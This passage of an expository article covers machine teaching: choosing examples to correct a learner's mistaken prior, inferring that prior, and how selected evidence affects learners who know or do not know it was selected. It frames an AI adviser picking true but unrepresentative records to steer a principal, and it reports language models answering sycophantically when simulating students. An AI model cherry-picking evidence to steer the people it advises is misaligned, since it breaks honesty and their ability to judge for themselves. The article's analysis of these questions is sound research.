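The total length of the chosen journeys is always 12 minutes less than that of a representative set, and this shortfall is less noticeable when it is spread over more journeys. With a single example, the teacher would need a journey of minus two minutes, which is impossible.

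How odd the best examples look also depends on how much journey times vary. If the standard deviation is 3 minutes, four randomly chosen journeys will average 7 minutes or less about 2 per cent of the time.

Since only the total matters to this learner, the teacher could show four journeys of exactly seven minutes each. Zhu calls such a set "alarming", because identical examples contradict the variance the learner has assumed. The set still works because the learner never reconsiders the variance. A real passenger might reconsider it, and could learn the right average but form a false idea of how regular the buses are.

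Zhu also worked out a case in which the learner is unsure about the spread as well as the average. The quantity has three dimensions, with a true average of (0, 0, 0), and the learner expects (1, 1, 1). The best four examples form a tetrahedron, which conveys the spread. Its centre is at (−1/4, −1/4, −1/4), on the far side of the truth from the learner's guess. This set has a teaching impedance of 1.69. For comparison, Zhu drew 100,000 sets of four random examples, whose impedance averaged 9.06 and was never below 1.99.

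### When it is best not to teach

More examples make the learner surer of the truth, but each adds less than the one before. With a cost of *c* per example, Zhu finds that the best number is

$$n = \frac{1}{2c} - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

For the bus passenger, this gives four examples when *c* is 1/12. If the prior variance σ₀² is below 2*c*σ², the formula gives a negative number, and Zhu concludes that the teacher should show nothing. He explains that such a learner is too stubborn for the small change in belief to justify the effort. For the passenger, teaching stops being worthwhile once *c* reaches 1/4.

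This condition underestimates the benefit of teaching learners who are badly wrong. The derivation treats *n* as continuous and assumes that the examples always bring the learner's mean to the truth, which zero examples cannot do. Without an example, the passenger's estimate remains six minutes off, which adds (μ\* − μ₀)²/2σ₀² to the loss, or 4 if the standard deviation of the journeys is 3 minutes. A single constructed example of −2 removes this error and makes the posterior slightly narrower, lowering the loss by 4.2 in total, so it is worth showing if the teaching effort it adds is no more than 4.2. Even an ordinary ten-minute journey lowers the loss by 1.5. Zhu's condition is sound for a learner whose estimate is already about right and who would only become more confident.

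### Ten examples from three categories

Zhu's next case has three categories, which really occur 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time. The learner believes nearly the reverse, with prior counts of 6, 3 and 1. (This is a Dirichlet prior, the extension of the Beta to more than two outcomes.)

If there is no penalty for using more examples, the teacher can overwhelm the prior with data. Zhu's program chose 3,215 examples in almost exactly the true proportions, and stopped only because it had reached a limit on its search. But with a penalty of 0.3 per example, the best set has only ten examples, with none from the first category, two from the second and eight from the third.

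The set (1, 3, 6) also has ten examples and matches the true proportions exactly, but its teaching impedance is 4.51, against 2.65 for (0, 2, 8). The difference comes from the learner's prior counts. With these added, the learner's estimates are 35, 30 and 35 per cent after (1, 3, 6), and 30, 25 and 45 per cent after (0, 2, 8). The posterior density at the true proportions is more than six times as high after (0, 2, 8).

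Those estimates are still far from 10, 30 and 60. The teacher can withhold examples of the first category but can't remove the six imaginary ones the learner started with. Making the estimates exactly right would take at least 50 examples, split 0, 15 and 35, and at a penalty of 0.3 each, the total penalty would far exceed the value of the improvement. The best set is not especially unusual, since ten random draws would produce it about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the perfectly representative set.

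### The supplier's records

The same reasoning applies to the manager, whose prior for the rate of late deliveries is Beta(8, 2) when the true rate is 0.3. To bring the mean of a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior to a true rate θ with *n* records, the number of late ones should be

$$n\theta - (a+b)\left(\frac{a}{a+b} - \theta\right)$$

For the manager this is 0.3*n* − 5, so the adviser should include five fewer late deliveries than a representative sample of the same size would contain. Out of 100 records, he should show her 25 late ones instead of 30, and out of 20, one instead of six. With 16 or fewer records, her estimate stays too high even if none are late.

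The adviser has 14 on-time records and 6 late ones, so he can't put together a set of 19 on-time records and 1 late one. The table shows what he can achieve.

| Records shown | Manager's posterior | Her estimate | Her posterior density at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 3 late, 7 on time | Beta(11, 9) | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| All 20 | Beta(14, 16) | 0.467 | 0.82 |
| 7 on time | Beta(8, 9) | 0.471 | 1.30 |
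| 14 on time | Beta(8, 16) | 0.333 | 4.07 |

Of the 105 possible selections, showing her only the 14 on-time records brings her estimate closest to the truth and gives the true value its highest density in her posterior. These records are therefore the best choice under either version of the posterior-effect criterion. If she saw ten representative records instead, she would still think the supplier was late more often than not, and would drop it.

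Seven on-time records move her estimate almost exactly as far as all 20 do. Her posterior density at the true rate is even higher after the seven, because less evidence leaves her posterior wider. If each record carried a penalty of 0.3, these seven would be the best set. The reduction in the number of records is larger when the adviser wants more accuracy. Thirteen on-time records bring her estimate within 0.05 of the truth, while a representative sample would need 90.

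All 14 records are true, but they are misleading as a sample. A supplier that is late 30 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of making 14 deliveries in a row on time. Someone with no opinion about the supplier (a Beta(1, 1) prior) would estimate from the same records that it is late 6 per cent of the time. Only someone whose prior is wrong in roughly the same way as the manager's would reach the right estimate from these records.

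### Inventing examples and selecting them

In the bus and category cases, the teacher may use any example. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) calls this constructive teaching and contrasts it with pool-based teaching, in which the teacher has to choose from a finite collection of real items. The manager's adviser is limited to pool-based teaching. He could bring her estimate to exactly 0.3 by inventing five more on-time deliveries, but he would be lying to her.

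Constructive teaching doesn't always involve falsehood. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who may pick any item but must label it correctly, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label, and they note that lying may raise ethical questions in education. Their example is a learner who fits a straight line through the origin by ridge regression, which pulls the slope toward zero much as a prior centred on zero would. If the true slope and the strength of the pull are both 1, a learner shown the true point (1, 1) estimates a slope of 1/2. A lying teacher can correct this estimate to exactly 1 by showing the false point (1, 2) instead. An honest teacher can come very close by showing a true point farther from the origin, such as (10, 10), which gives a slope of 0.99.

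Selecting from real data can help even when the learner has no prior to correct. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner who estimates the mean of a bell curve by averaging the examples. With 100 random examples from a curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average is typically off by about 0.08. If a teacher who knows the mean gives the learner only the closest example, the estimate is typically off by about 0.01. Ma and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with the number of examples available, *n*. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√*n* if the learner uses them all, 1/*n* if the teacher picks the best one, and 1/*n*² if the teacher picks the best pair.

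Selection can therefore improve on the full data in two ways, by correcting sampling error and by compensating for the learner's prior. The adviser's 20 records happen to match the true rate exactly, so there is no sampling error to correct. Showing the manager only the on-time records helps solely because it compensates for her prior.

Real teaching problems have too many possible sets of examples to check one by one. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) wanted to train online workers to sort images, for example into butterflies and moths, using a small pool of correctly labelled pictures. Their learner starts with a prior over possible sorting rules and follows one rule until a picture contradicts it. It then switches to another, favouring rules that had a high prior and have fitted the pictures so far. The teacher wants the fewest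 pictures that bring the learner's expected error below some limit.

Singla and colleagues proved that this problem is at least as hard as set cover, and designed a greedy method that is guaranteed to get close to the optimum. At each step it adds the picture that takes the most weight away from wrong rules, counting a rule more heavily the more plausible the learner finds it and the more mistakes it would cause. The guarantee is weaker when the learner initially gives the right rule a low probability. The teacher adapts to the learner's prior by choosing which mistakes to disprove first, and every label is true.

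Teaching several people at once makes it harder to compensate for their priors. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who must give everyone the same examples generally can't teach them all perfectly, and might aim to minimize the worst-off learner's error. Suppose the manager has a colleague who thinks the supplier is hardly ever late, with a prior of Beta(1, 9). The 14 on-time records alone would move his estimate from 0.10 to 0.04, further from the truth. All 20 records would leave the manager at 0.47 and the colleague at 0.23. The set with the smallest worst-case error leaves out just two of the late records and brings them to 0.43 and 0.18, so the best set for a mixed audience can be close to the whole file.

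### Extensions to other learners and other kinds of evidence

The models so far assume that learners can always tell whether an example fits a hypothesis, but people and language models sometimes get this wrong. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) gives the example of teaching "numbers that end in 7" with 27. This should rule out "prime numbers", but it won't for a learner who mistakes 27 for a prime. Showing 13 as a number that does not belong may be a safer way to rule out the primes.

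In Telle and colleagues' model, the teacher knows how often the learner makes each kind of slip and looks for a small set of examples that will probably lead to an approximately correct conclusion. A learner who discards a hypothesis at the first apparent contradiction does badly, because each further example is another chance to reject the correct hypothesis by mistake. A more cautious learner counts how many examples seem to fit each hypothesis and picks the hypothesis with the highest count. The researchers proved that extra examples never hurt this learner if slips happen less than half the time and are equally likely for every hypothesis.

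The researchers tried the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small language model chosen because stronger ones hardly ever made mistakes on the task. They first measured how often it wrongly judged whether 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 divides a given number. Then they gave it a number that only one of the five divides and asked which one. When they used numbers the model had judged reliably, it answered wrongly less than 10 per cent of the time, and often never. With other numbers, the error rate was often over 50 per cent. The method helped much less on a harder task with two numbers, one that the target divides and one that it doesn't. Even with pairs chosen by the researchers' methods, the model answered wrongly between 39 and 100 per cent of the time.

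*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* tests language models as teachers. A model sees the route that a learner took through a network with rewards along the way, then reveals one link to help the learner plan a better route. Most models' choices best matched those of a teacher who infers from the route which links the learner doesn't know about. Explicitly prompting the models to make that inference did not reliably improve their later teaching.

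Other researchers apply optimal teaching to reward functions, the numerical goals that robots and other artificial agents pursue. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of feedback. Demonstrations of good behaviour narrowed down the possible goals most when the agent got only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons between two courses of action were most informative when feedback was unlimited. Larian and colleagues also proved that some goals can't be told apart in a single environment, however much feedback the agent gets, so their teacher first selects the environments and then the feedback for each.

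Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had a simulated teacher choose pairs of actions and indicate the better one. A learner who picks its own pairs can expect each answer to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, because it doesn't know what the answer will be. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that eliminates three quarters. In the simulations, learners with such a teacher needed about half as many rounds as learners who picked their own pairs. Part of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing what the others had taught, because none of them knew how the others had changed the learner's beliefs.

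## What a teacher must know about the learner's beliefs

The adviser in the supplier example could identify the 14 on-time records as the best choice only because he knew the manager's exact prior. In practice he would have to estimate it, and if his estimate were bad enough, the records he chose would leave her further from the truth than records chosen without regard to her beliefs.

### The cost of a wrong guess

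The bus passenger who expects a 16-minute journey, when the true average is 10, shows how much an error in the estimate matters. Let *k* stand for σ²/σ₀², the number of imaginary journeys behind the passenger's prior. Suppose the teacher knows *k* but takes the prior mean to be *m* when it is really μ₀. Prior compensation then leads the teacher to choose *n* journeys with a total length of *k*(μ\* − *m*) + *n*μ\*. Combining these with the passenger's real prior gives an estimate of

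$$\frac{k\mu_0 + k(\mu^* - m) + n\mu^*}{k+n} = \mu^* + \frac{k(\mu_0 - m)}{k+n}$$

The passenger's final estimate is therefore off by the teacher's error about the prior mean, multiplied by *k*/(*k* + *n*). Neutral journeys that average exactly μ\* leave an error of *k*(μ₀ − μ\*)/(*k* + *n*). A targeting teacher who guessed that the passenger was already right would leave the same error. Targeting therefore helps only when the teacher's guess is closer to the passenger's prior mean than the truth is.

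With *k* = 2 and four journeys, the results are as follows.

| Teacher's guess at the prior mean | Average of the journeys shown | Passenger's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 12.7 |
| 10 (the same as neutral evidence) | 10 | 12 |
| 12 | 9 | 11.3 |
| 16 (correct) | 7 | 10 |
| 22 | 4 | 8 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 7 |

A guess of 12 is four minutes too low but still improves on neutral evidence. A guess of 22 only matches neutral evidence, since both leave the passenger two minutes out, though in opposite directions. Any guess between 10 and 22 helps. The teacher therefore only needs to know which way the learner is wrong and to guess less than twice the actual size of the mistake.

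After 100 journeys, the passenger's estimate would be only 0.12 minutes off whether the teacher used neutral evidence or guessed 22, so the teacher's guess matters most when there is little time for evidence.

The calculation assumes that the teacher knows *k*, but a teacher can also misjudge how firmly the learner holds a belief. If the teacher correctly puts the prior mean at 16 but thinks it is based on four imaginary journeys instead of two, the teacher will choose journeys that average 4 minutes, and the passenger's estimate will end at 8, just as with the guess of 22.

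The manager's adviser has a similar margin for error. He might show her only the 14 on-time records because he thinks her prior is Beta(8, 2). If it is really Beta(5, 5), her estimate will fall to 0.21, whereas all 20 records would have brought it to 0.37, which is closer to the true rate of 0.3. For a prior worth ten records, showing the whole file is better whenever her starting estimate is below about 0.53.

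A teacher who is unsure of the learner's prior can still benefit, on average, from targeting evidence to it. To minimise squared error, the best value for *m* is the probability-weighted average of the prior means the teacher thinks possible. If the teacher's probabilities are well calibrated, evidence chosen this way does at least as well on average as neutral evidence. That is no longer guaranteed if the teacher is overconfident about the learner's beliefs. If the teacher has no idea which way the learner errs, so that the average equals the truth, the two methods select the same evidence.

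### How well people judge what learners believe

*When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of overconfidence in a simple task. A machine lights up when blocks B and E are both on it, and three other blocks make no difference. The researchers explained this to 20 adults and asked each to make between 3 and 20 examples for someone who knew nothing about the machine. The adults made 8.2 examples on average. They rated their confidence that a learner would work out the rule at an average of 6.05 out of 7, and nobody gave a rating below 5.

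Ten learners then studied each teacher's examples and judged which of the 31 possible combinations of blocks would light up the machine. Half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake, and the other half were right about 71 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked how the machine worked, 42 learners understood that it needed a certain combination of blocks but did not identify the right one. Another 45 had the wrong kind of explanation. Some thought the distance between the blocks mattered, and others thought the letters on them had to spell a word.

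To find out whether the examples were at fault, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a simulated Bayesian learner that considered only 30 rules, each involving one block or two blocks joined by "and" or "or". The examples from 15 of the 20 teachers raised its belief in the true rule above 0.95. When the researchers expanded the set to 120 rules, including ones such as "B together with either C or E", only five teachers' examples met that threshold. The simulated learner never found another rule more probable than the true one, but too many other rules remained plausible. Most of the teachers had apparently chosen good examples for a learner who considers fewer rules than real learners do.

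A second experiment supported this explanation. Another 200 people first learned how two similar machines worked, both of which depended only on which blocks were on top, and then saw the same examples. 75 per cent described the rule correctly, compared with 52 per cent in the first experiment. The number with the wrong kind of explanation fell from 45 to 7, but the number who looked for a combination of blocks and got it wrong fell only from 42 to 39. The training had narrowed the hypothesis space by removing the strangest alternatives, but the examples still did not rule out some of the more ordinary ones.

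A teacher can more easily allow for error in judging a learner's estimate than for a hypothesis the teacher has overlooked. An adviser who is unsure of a manager's estimate can consider a range of values, but that won't help if she holds a theory that has never occurred to him, such as a suspicion about winter deliveries. He would do better to ask her what she thinks is going on.

The experiment had only 20 teachers and one rule, and the teachers never saw how their learners responded. But contact with learners does not always solve the problem. Aboody and colleagues cite a study in which college students tutored 13- and 14-year-olds about the circulatory system for up to two hours. The tutors could ask whatever they liked but still tended to overestimate how much their students knew.

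When a learner states a mistaken belief, even young children can sometimes choose the right evidence to correct it. *Children's developing theory of mind and pedagogical evidence selection*, by Bass, Gopnik and colleagues, reports three experiments with 205 preschoolers. In the first, red blocks of any shape made a toy light up. An adult saw a red square light it up, for example, and said that square blocks made it work. Later the child put a red square and a red circle on the toy together, and the adult asked the child to point and explain why it had lit up. The circle was the more useful block to point to because it contradicted the adult's theory.

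Fifteen of the 20 four-year-olds pointed to the contradicting block first, which is more than expected by chance. Only ten of the 20 three-year-olds did. For another 20 four-year-olds, the adult had also seen just one red block but had reached the correct rule. Nine of these children pointed to the block the adult had not seen, so the children in the first group were probably not just pointing at whatever was new to the adult. The groups were small, though, and neither the difference between the ages nor the difference between the two groups of four-year-olds was statistically significant.

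The second experiment linked this skill to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. Bass and colleagues tested whether 84 children understood that people can have false beliefs, then asked them to choose one of three blocks to show an adult. When the adult was mistaken, 58 per cent of the children who had passed the tests chose the block that would correct the mistake, compared with 28 per cent of those who had failed. The two groups were about the same age. But 46 per cent of those who passed chose the equivalent block for an adult who already knew the rule, so it isn't clear how much the adult's mistake influenced their choice.

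The researchers also gave the children a chance to correct the mistake with a negative example. A purple square that did not light up the toy would have shown that being square was not enough. Only four children chose it. In the third experiment, children who passed the false-belief tests needed an average of 0.6 prompts to demonstrate fully how a toy worked, compared with 1.3 for the other children.

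The adult told these children what he or she believed, and the experimenter checked that they remembered it. The adults who taught the block machine had to imagine their learners' theories. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but together they suggest that finding out what a learner believes may be harder than choosing evidence once the belief is known.

Teachers may get better at judging what a learner believes by going through the learning themselves. In a thesis on teaching, Stanciu reports two experiments in which people taught categories better if they had first done some active learning. An expert may have forgotten which wrong ideas seemed plausible at the start.

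### Inferring the prior from the learner's responses

Teachers can also learn about a learner's prior from what the learner says and does. Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, describe this as a problem that teacher and learner solve together. In such a hierarchical model, the teacher assigns probabilities to the priors the learner might have and updates them by Bayes' rule as the learner responds.

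Suppose the adviser thinks the manager's prior is equally likely to be Beta(8, 2) or Beta(2, 8). He asks her to predict whether the next delivery will be late, and she says yes. If she would say this 80 per cent of the time with the first prior and 20 per cent of the time with the second, the probability he gives the first should rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

In two online experiments with 312 adults, Chen and colleagues found that teachers chose examples that took account of learners' background knowledge, and adjusted the examples when learners gave feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples did not fit what they already knew. This is encouraging for advisers, because people may volunteer a correction when an adviser has misjudged them. But the principal has to be able to reply, which the learners in the block-machine experiment could not do.

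The simplest way to find out someone's estimate is often to ask, but the answer does not show how firmly they hold it. Two managers with priors of Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) would both say that 80 per cent of deliveries are late. The adviser could tell them apart by showing each one a single on-time record and asking again. The first manager's estimate would drop to 73 per cent, and the second's only to 79 per cent. If the managers follow Bayes' rule, the adviser can work out each one's whole prior from their two answers. Real people's answers would be rougher, so the adviser would need more of them.

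*Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) introduces AdapT, a set of tests that measure how well a computer can teach students whose misconceptions it doesn't know. In one task, some simulated students keep the common denominator when they multiply fractions, as they would when adding, so they answer 1/5 × 2/5 with 2/5 instead of 2/25. Others add fractions as though they were multiplying. The first kind of student needs to see multiplication examples, and the second needs addition examples. The teacher asks a question, sees the student's guess, and then reveals the correct answer.

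Ross and Andreas also designed a teaching method called AToM, which repeats two steps. First it looks for the type of student, *t*, that best explains all the guesses so far:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t} \sum_i \log P(\text{guess}_i \mid \text{question}_i,\ \text{earlier examples},\ t)$$

After estimating the student's type, the teacher assumes the student has that type's prior and chooses the example that would give the correct concept its highest posterior probability. This second step applies the posterior-effect criterion to an estimated prior.

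In simulations, AToM taught almost as efficiently as a method that knew the student's type from the start. A method that guessed the type at random and never revised its guess did worse. Knowing the type helps because only a few examples may reveal a particular mistake. If a function gives an answer only for numbers greater than 2, and a student thinks the cutoff is 4, then 3 and 4 are the only whole numbers that can expose the error.

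AToM acts on the single most likely type of student, even when another is nearly as likely, and it doesn't ask questions just to find out more about the student. It also needs a list of possible types in advance. If the student's misconception is not on the list, AToM will choose the nearest type that is, which is much the same mistake the human teachers made with the block machine.

Ross and Andreas then tested AToM on people, who had ten minutes to work out what a mystery function did. A misleading hint gave each person a false belief, either about which numbers the function worked for or about what it calculated. They compared AToM with random examples and with GPT-4, then a leading language model. AToM and GPT-4 taught about equally well. Both were better than random examples, but only for people with a false belief about which numbers the function worked for.

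AToM identified which false belief a person had 71 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-4 taught just as well as AToM, so its success probably depended on something other than diagnosis. Ross and Andreas note that it tended to start with small numbers, which people may find easier to work with. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of what language models can do now. But they show that a teacher can get good results without knowing what a learner believes, which means good results are not evidence that the teacher has understood the learner.

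### When watching the learner speeds up teaching

Watching a learner's responses helps a teacher who doesn't know the learner's prior. If the teacher already knows the prior, whether watching still helps depends on how the learner updates her beliefs. A naive Bayesian learner always reaches the same posterior from the same prior and evidence, so an adviser who knew the manager's prior exactly could choose every record to show her in advance and would gain nothing by watching her.

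*Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) studies learners who hold one hypothesis at a time and, when the examples contradict it, switch to another that fits everything seen so far. Some of these learners always rank the hypotheses in the same order, whichever one they currently hold. The paper proves that watching such learners does not reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case, because the teacher has to rule out every hypothesis they rank as high as the truth or higher, and that list stays the same throughout.

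Other learners prefer a new hypothesis close to their current one. Suppose a learner thinks a pattern on a grid is two rectangles when it is really one. The learner would rather shrink or shift a rectangle than abandon it. A teacher who can see the learner's current guess can first choose examples that eliminate the unwanted rectangle, then examples that correct the edges of the other. Otherwise, the teacher has to prepare for every guess the learner might move to.

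Chen, Singla and colleagues proved that a teacher who can't see the learner's guesses may need many times more examples than one who can. If the learner's first guess covers *N* squares of the grid, the ratio of their example counts grows at least as fast as *N*/log *N*. They also showed that watching can help only if the learner's preferences depend on its current hypothesis and some hypotheses are tied, so that the teacher can't predict exactly where the learner will go next.

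People seem to meet these conditions at least partly. When 215 people drew rectangles to fit coloured squares and then had to revise them, they tended to keep the same number of rectangles and make small changes. The software let them drag the existing edges, which may have encouraged this. In a teaching experiment with 200 people, a method that chose examples based on their guesses needed the fewest examples overall. Its advantage was large when people had to go from two rectangles to one, but when the correct answer was two rectangles, a method that didn't use their guesses did nearly as well.

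An adviser has the most reason to check on a principal's progress when the principal has to give up part of an explanation rather than just adjust it. A manager who believes a supplier has unreliable drivers and a badly run warehouse might respond to good evidence that the drivers are reliable by blaming the warehouse more. The adviser would need to know that before deciding what to show her next.

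Even an accurate picture of a learner can go out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni, whose simulated teachers lost part of their advantage when they took turns, call this "teacher-model drift" and measure it in bits. An example that rules out half of the remaining possibilities provides one bit of information, and one that rules out three quarters provides two. If another teacher has already halved the possibilities without the first teacher knowing, the drift is one bit. An example the first teacher expects to provide two bits may then provide only one, because the learner has already ruled out some of the same possibilities. The same could happen if the manager talks to a colleague between meetings with her adviser.

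One solution is for the learner to tell the teacher what it has learned. In the simplest version, the learner summarises what it now believes. A more sophisticated learner considers what the teacher probably thinks the learner believes, and chooses the statement that would best correct the teacher's errors. In simulations with four teachers, these tailored statements recovered much of the lost learning speed, while the simple summaries helped only in the smallest problems.

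Mirenzi and Admoni also asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They took turns with a second teacher, whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot learned the correct arrangement more accurately when it made tailored statements than when it made simple ones or none. The effects were small, and the participants' own lessons were not clearly more effective with tailored statements than with simple ones. Still, the idea could apply to advice. A principal who says "I already know that the drivers are reliable now" may help an adviser more than one who describes everything she thinks about the supplier.

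### Simulating a mistaken learner with a language model

An AI adviser might try to avoid these difficulties by simulating the principal. It could ask a language model to play someone with her beliefs, test facts on this simulated person, and give the principal whichever fact worked best. This would only be useful if the simulated person changed her mind for the same reasons as the principal.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested how well language models can play students who have made mistakes in mathematics. For example, a student might subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column of 82 − 25 and get 63 instead of 57. The researchers gave a model the problem and the wrong answer, told it to act as the student, and then gave it one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer,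 in this example by explaining how to borrow from the tens column. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong.

If the model is simulating the misconception faithfully, it should correct its answer mainly after targeted feedback. Do and colleagues measure this with a selective flip score:

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

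The three terms are the proportions of cases in which the model switches to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means the model always switches after targeted feedback and never after the other two kinds. A score of 0 means the content of the feedback makes no difference on average.

The researchers tested seven models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters on two sets of problems. No score was higher than 0.14, and most were close to 0. On a set of arithmetic problems, the largest model corrected its answer 96 per cent of the time after targeted feedback, 94 per cent after misaligned feedback and 93 per cent after generic feedback. It seems to have treated any sign of an error as a cue to solve the problem properly. Models that were better at solving the problems had lower scores, so using a more capable model may make the simulation worse. Asking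 the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

The models had to guess the misconception from the wrong answer, but difficulty in guessing doesn't fully explain the result. In another version of the test, Do and colleagues asked the models to explain the wrong answer before they received any feedback. The stronger models often gave a coherent explanation that matched the misconception but abandoned it as soon as they were corrected, so the belief they had described didn't affect how they responded to evidence.

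A perfect score may not be the right target, since some real students would find their own mistake if a teacher told them only that the answer was wrong. But feedback about the wrong misconception is unlikely to work almost as well for real students as feedback about the right one. An adviser can't use such a simulator to rank the facts it might give. The posterior-effect criterion requires predicting which facts will change the principal's mind more, and a simulated principal who accepts nearly every correction provides almost no information about that.

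Training can improve the simulation. When Do and colleagues trained two of the smaller models on examples of students who changed their minds selectively, the models' scores rose by 0.09 to 0.56. Some of the improvement carried over to the set of problems the models had not trained on.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small models to make particular mistakes in algebra, such as expanding *b*(*cx* + *d*) as *bcx* + *d*, which multiplies only the first term. A model trained on a single misconception learned it but also began to get other problems wrong, including ones to which the misconception did not apply. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely fixed this, and in some cases one correct solution for every four mistaken ones was enough. Models that learned ten misconceptions at once did not show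 this decline, and their accuracy when solving problems correctly rose from 93 to 98 per cent.

In both cases, the models needed training examples that showed each step of the mistaken working. Models that Liu and colleagues trained only on the final wrong answers reproduced the misconceptions less than 30 per cent of the time, even with 1,600 examples of a single misconception. An adviser who hears only a principal's conclusion may face a similar difficulty. When the manager says that the supplier is usually late, she might be relying on several late deliveries she remembers or on a rumour she once heard. Her estimate would be the same either way, but if it rests on the rumour, showing her that the rumour is false might change it more than any selection of delivery records would.

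## Learners who know, and do not know, that the evidence was selected

Prior compensation works only on a learner who treats selected evidence as a random sample. The adviser can bring the manager's estimate down to 0.33 with 14 on-time records because the manager treats them as 14 deliveries that happened to be on time. Zhu states this assumption explicitly, calling his learners "oblivious" to the teacher's selection. But people who ask for advice often know that the adviser has chosen what to tell them.

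### A manager who knows how her adviser chooses

Suppose the manager knows that her adviser holds 20 records and shows only the on-time ones. When he shows her 14, she can work out that the other six were late. She adds all 20 to her prior and ends at 0.467, the same value she would have reached from the full file, so the adviser gains nothing by leaving out the late records.

She doesn't have to be sure of his method. Suppose she thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that he drew 14 of the 20 records at random and a 5 per cent chance that he showed her all the on-time records and no others. Under her prior, the chance that 14 randomly drawn deliveries would all be on time is about 1 in 54,000, while the chance that a file of 20 would contain exactly 14 on-time deliveries is about 1 in 390. What she sees is about 140 times more likely under the second explanation than the first. Her probability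 that he showed her only the on-time records rises from 5 to 88 per cent, and her estimate ends at 0.45.

Someone with no opinion about the supplier could start with the same 5 per cent suspicion, see nothing odd in the 14 records, and become less suspicious, at 4 per cent. So compensating evidence looks most suspicious to the person whose mistake it would correct, because she finds it most surprising.

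### What an adviser's silence reveals

Economists have studied this problem with a seller in place of the adviser. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them but may not misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. If the buyer assumes that hidden data are average, a salesman with better data gains by showing them. The buyer then expects worse data from the salesmen who stay silent, so the best of those have a reason to speak, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing strategy and the buyer's suspicions match what salesmen hide, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

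A manager as sceptical as this buyer would assume that every record she hadn't seen was late. Seven on-time records had the same effect on the naive manager as the full file, but they would leave the sceptical manager at 0.70, because she would count the other 13 as late. Each further on-time record lowers her estimate by 1/30. The adviser therefore has a reason to show all 14, and her assumption about the remaining six is then correct.

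Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. When every record shown is an on-time delivery, that assumption adds very little information. If the manager has time for three records and knows that her adviser picks on-time ones whenever he can, she learns only that at least three of the 20 deliveries were on time. Her estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.75, whereas a naive manager's would fall to 0.62. If she knew the three records were drawn at random, her estimate would fall to 0.68 on average. So when time is short, neutral evidence can shift an aware manager's estimate more than targeted evidence does.

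The adviser does worse if the learner doesn't know how many records he has, a case that Milgrom leaves open. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to hold 20 or 70. Fourteen on-time deliveries out of 70 is what she would expect from a supplier that is late 80 per cent of the time. She becomes 94 per cent sure that he is hiding 56 late deliveries, and her estimate of the late rate drops only to 0.78. He could have lowered it to 0.467 by showing her the whole file, if he could convince her that it was complete.

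Many people are less sceptical than these models require. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders, on average, correctly anticipated how receivers would react. A real manager may therefore be only partly aware that the evidence was selected, and an adviser who wanted to compensate for her prior would also have to estimate how suspicious she is.

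The choice of evidence can influence even a learner who knows exactly how it was chosen. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a judge thinks a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty, and will convict if that chance reaches 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run but must report whatever it finds. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. An incriminating result leaves the judge exactly 50 per cent sure, so she convicts. She does this 60 per cent of the time, even though she knows how he designed the investigation and that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent. Bayes' rule requires only that her possible posteriors average out to her prior, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. An adviser could do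 something similar by promising, before he opened the file, to say only whether more than six of the 20 deliveries were late. A truthful "no" would take the aware manager to 0.44, slightly closer to the truth than the full file would.

### When awareness helps the learner

In the supplier example, the adviser fails with an aware learner because he chose the records for a naive one. A teacher who expects an aware learner can choose differently, and may need fewer examples. Zhu points out that a naive learner needs two items in his threshold task, while an aware learner may need only one, placed exactly at the threshold. From a black item there, a naive learner can infer only that the threshold is no higher than that point. An aware learner can ask why the teacher picked that item rather than any other black one, and conclude that it marks the threshold.

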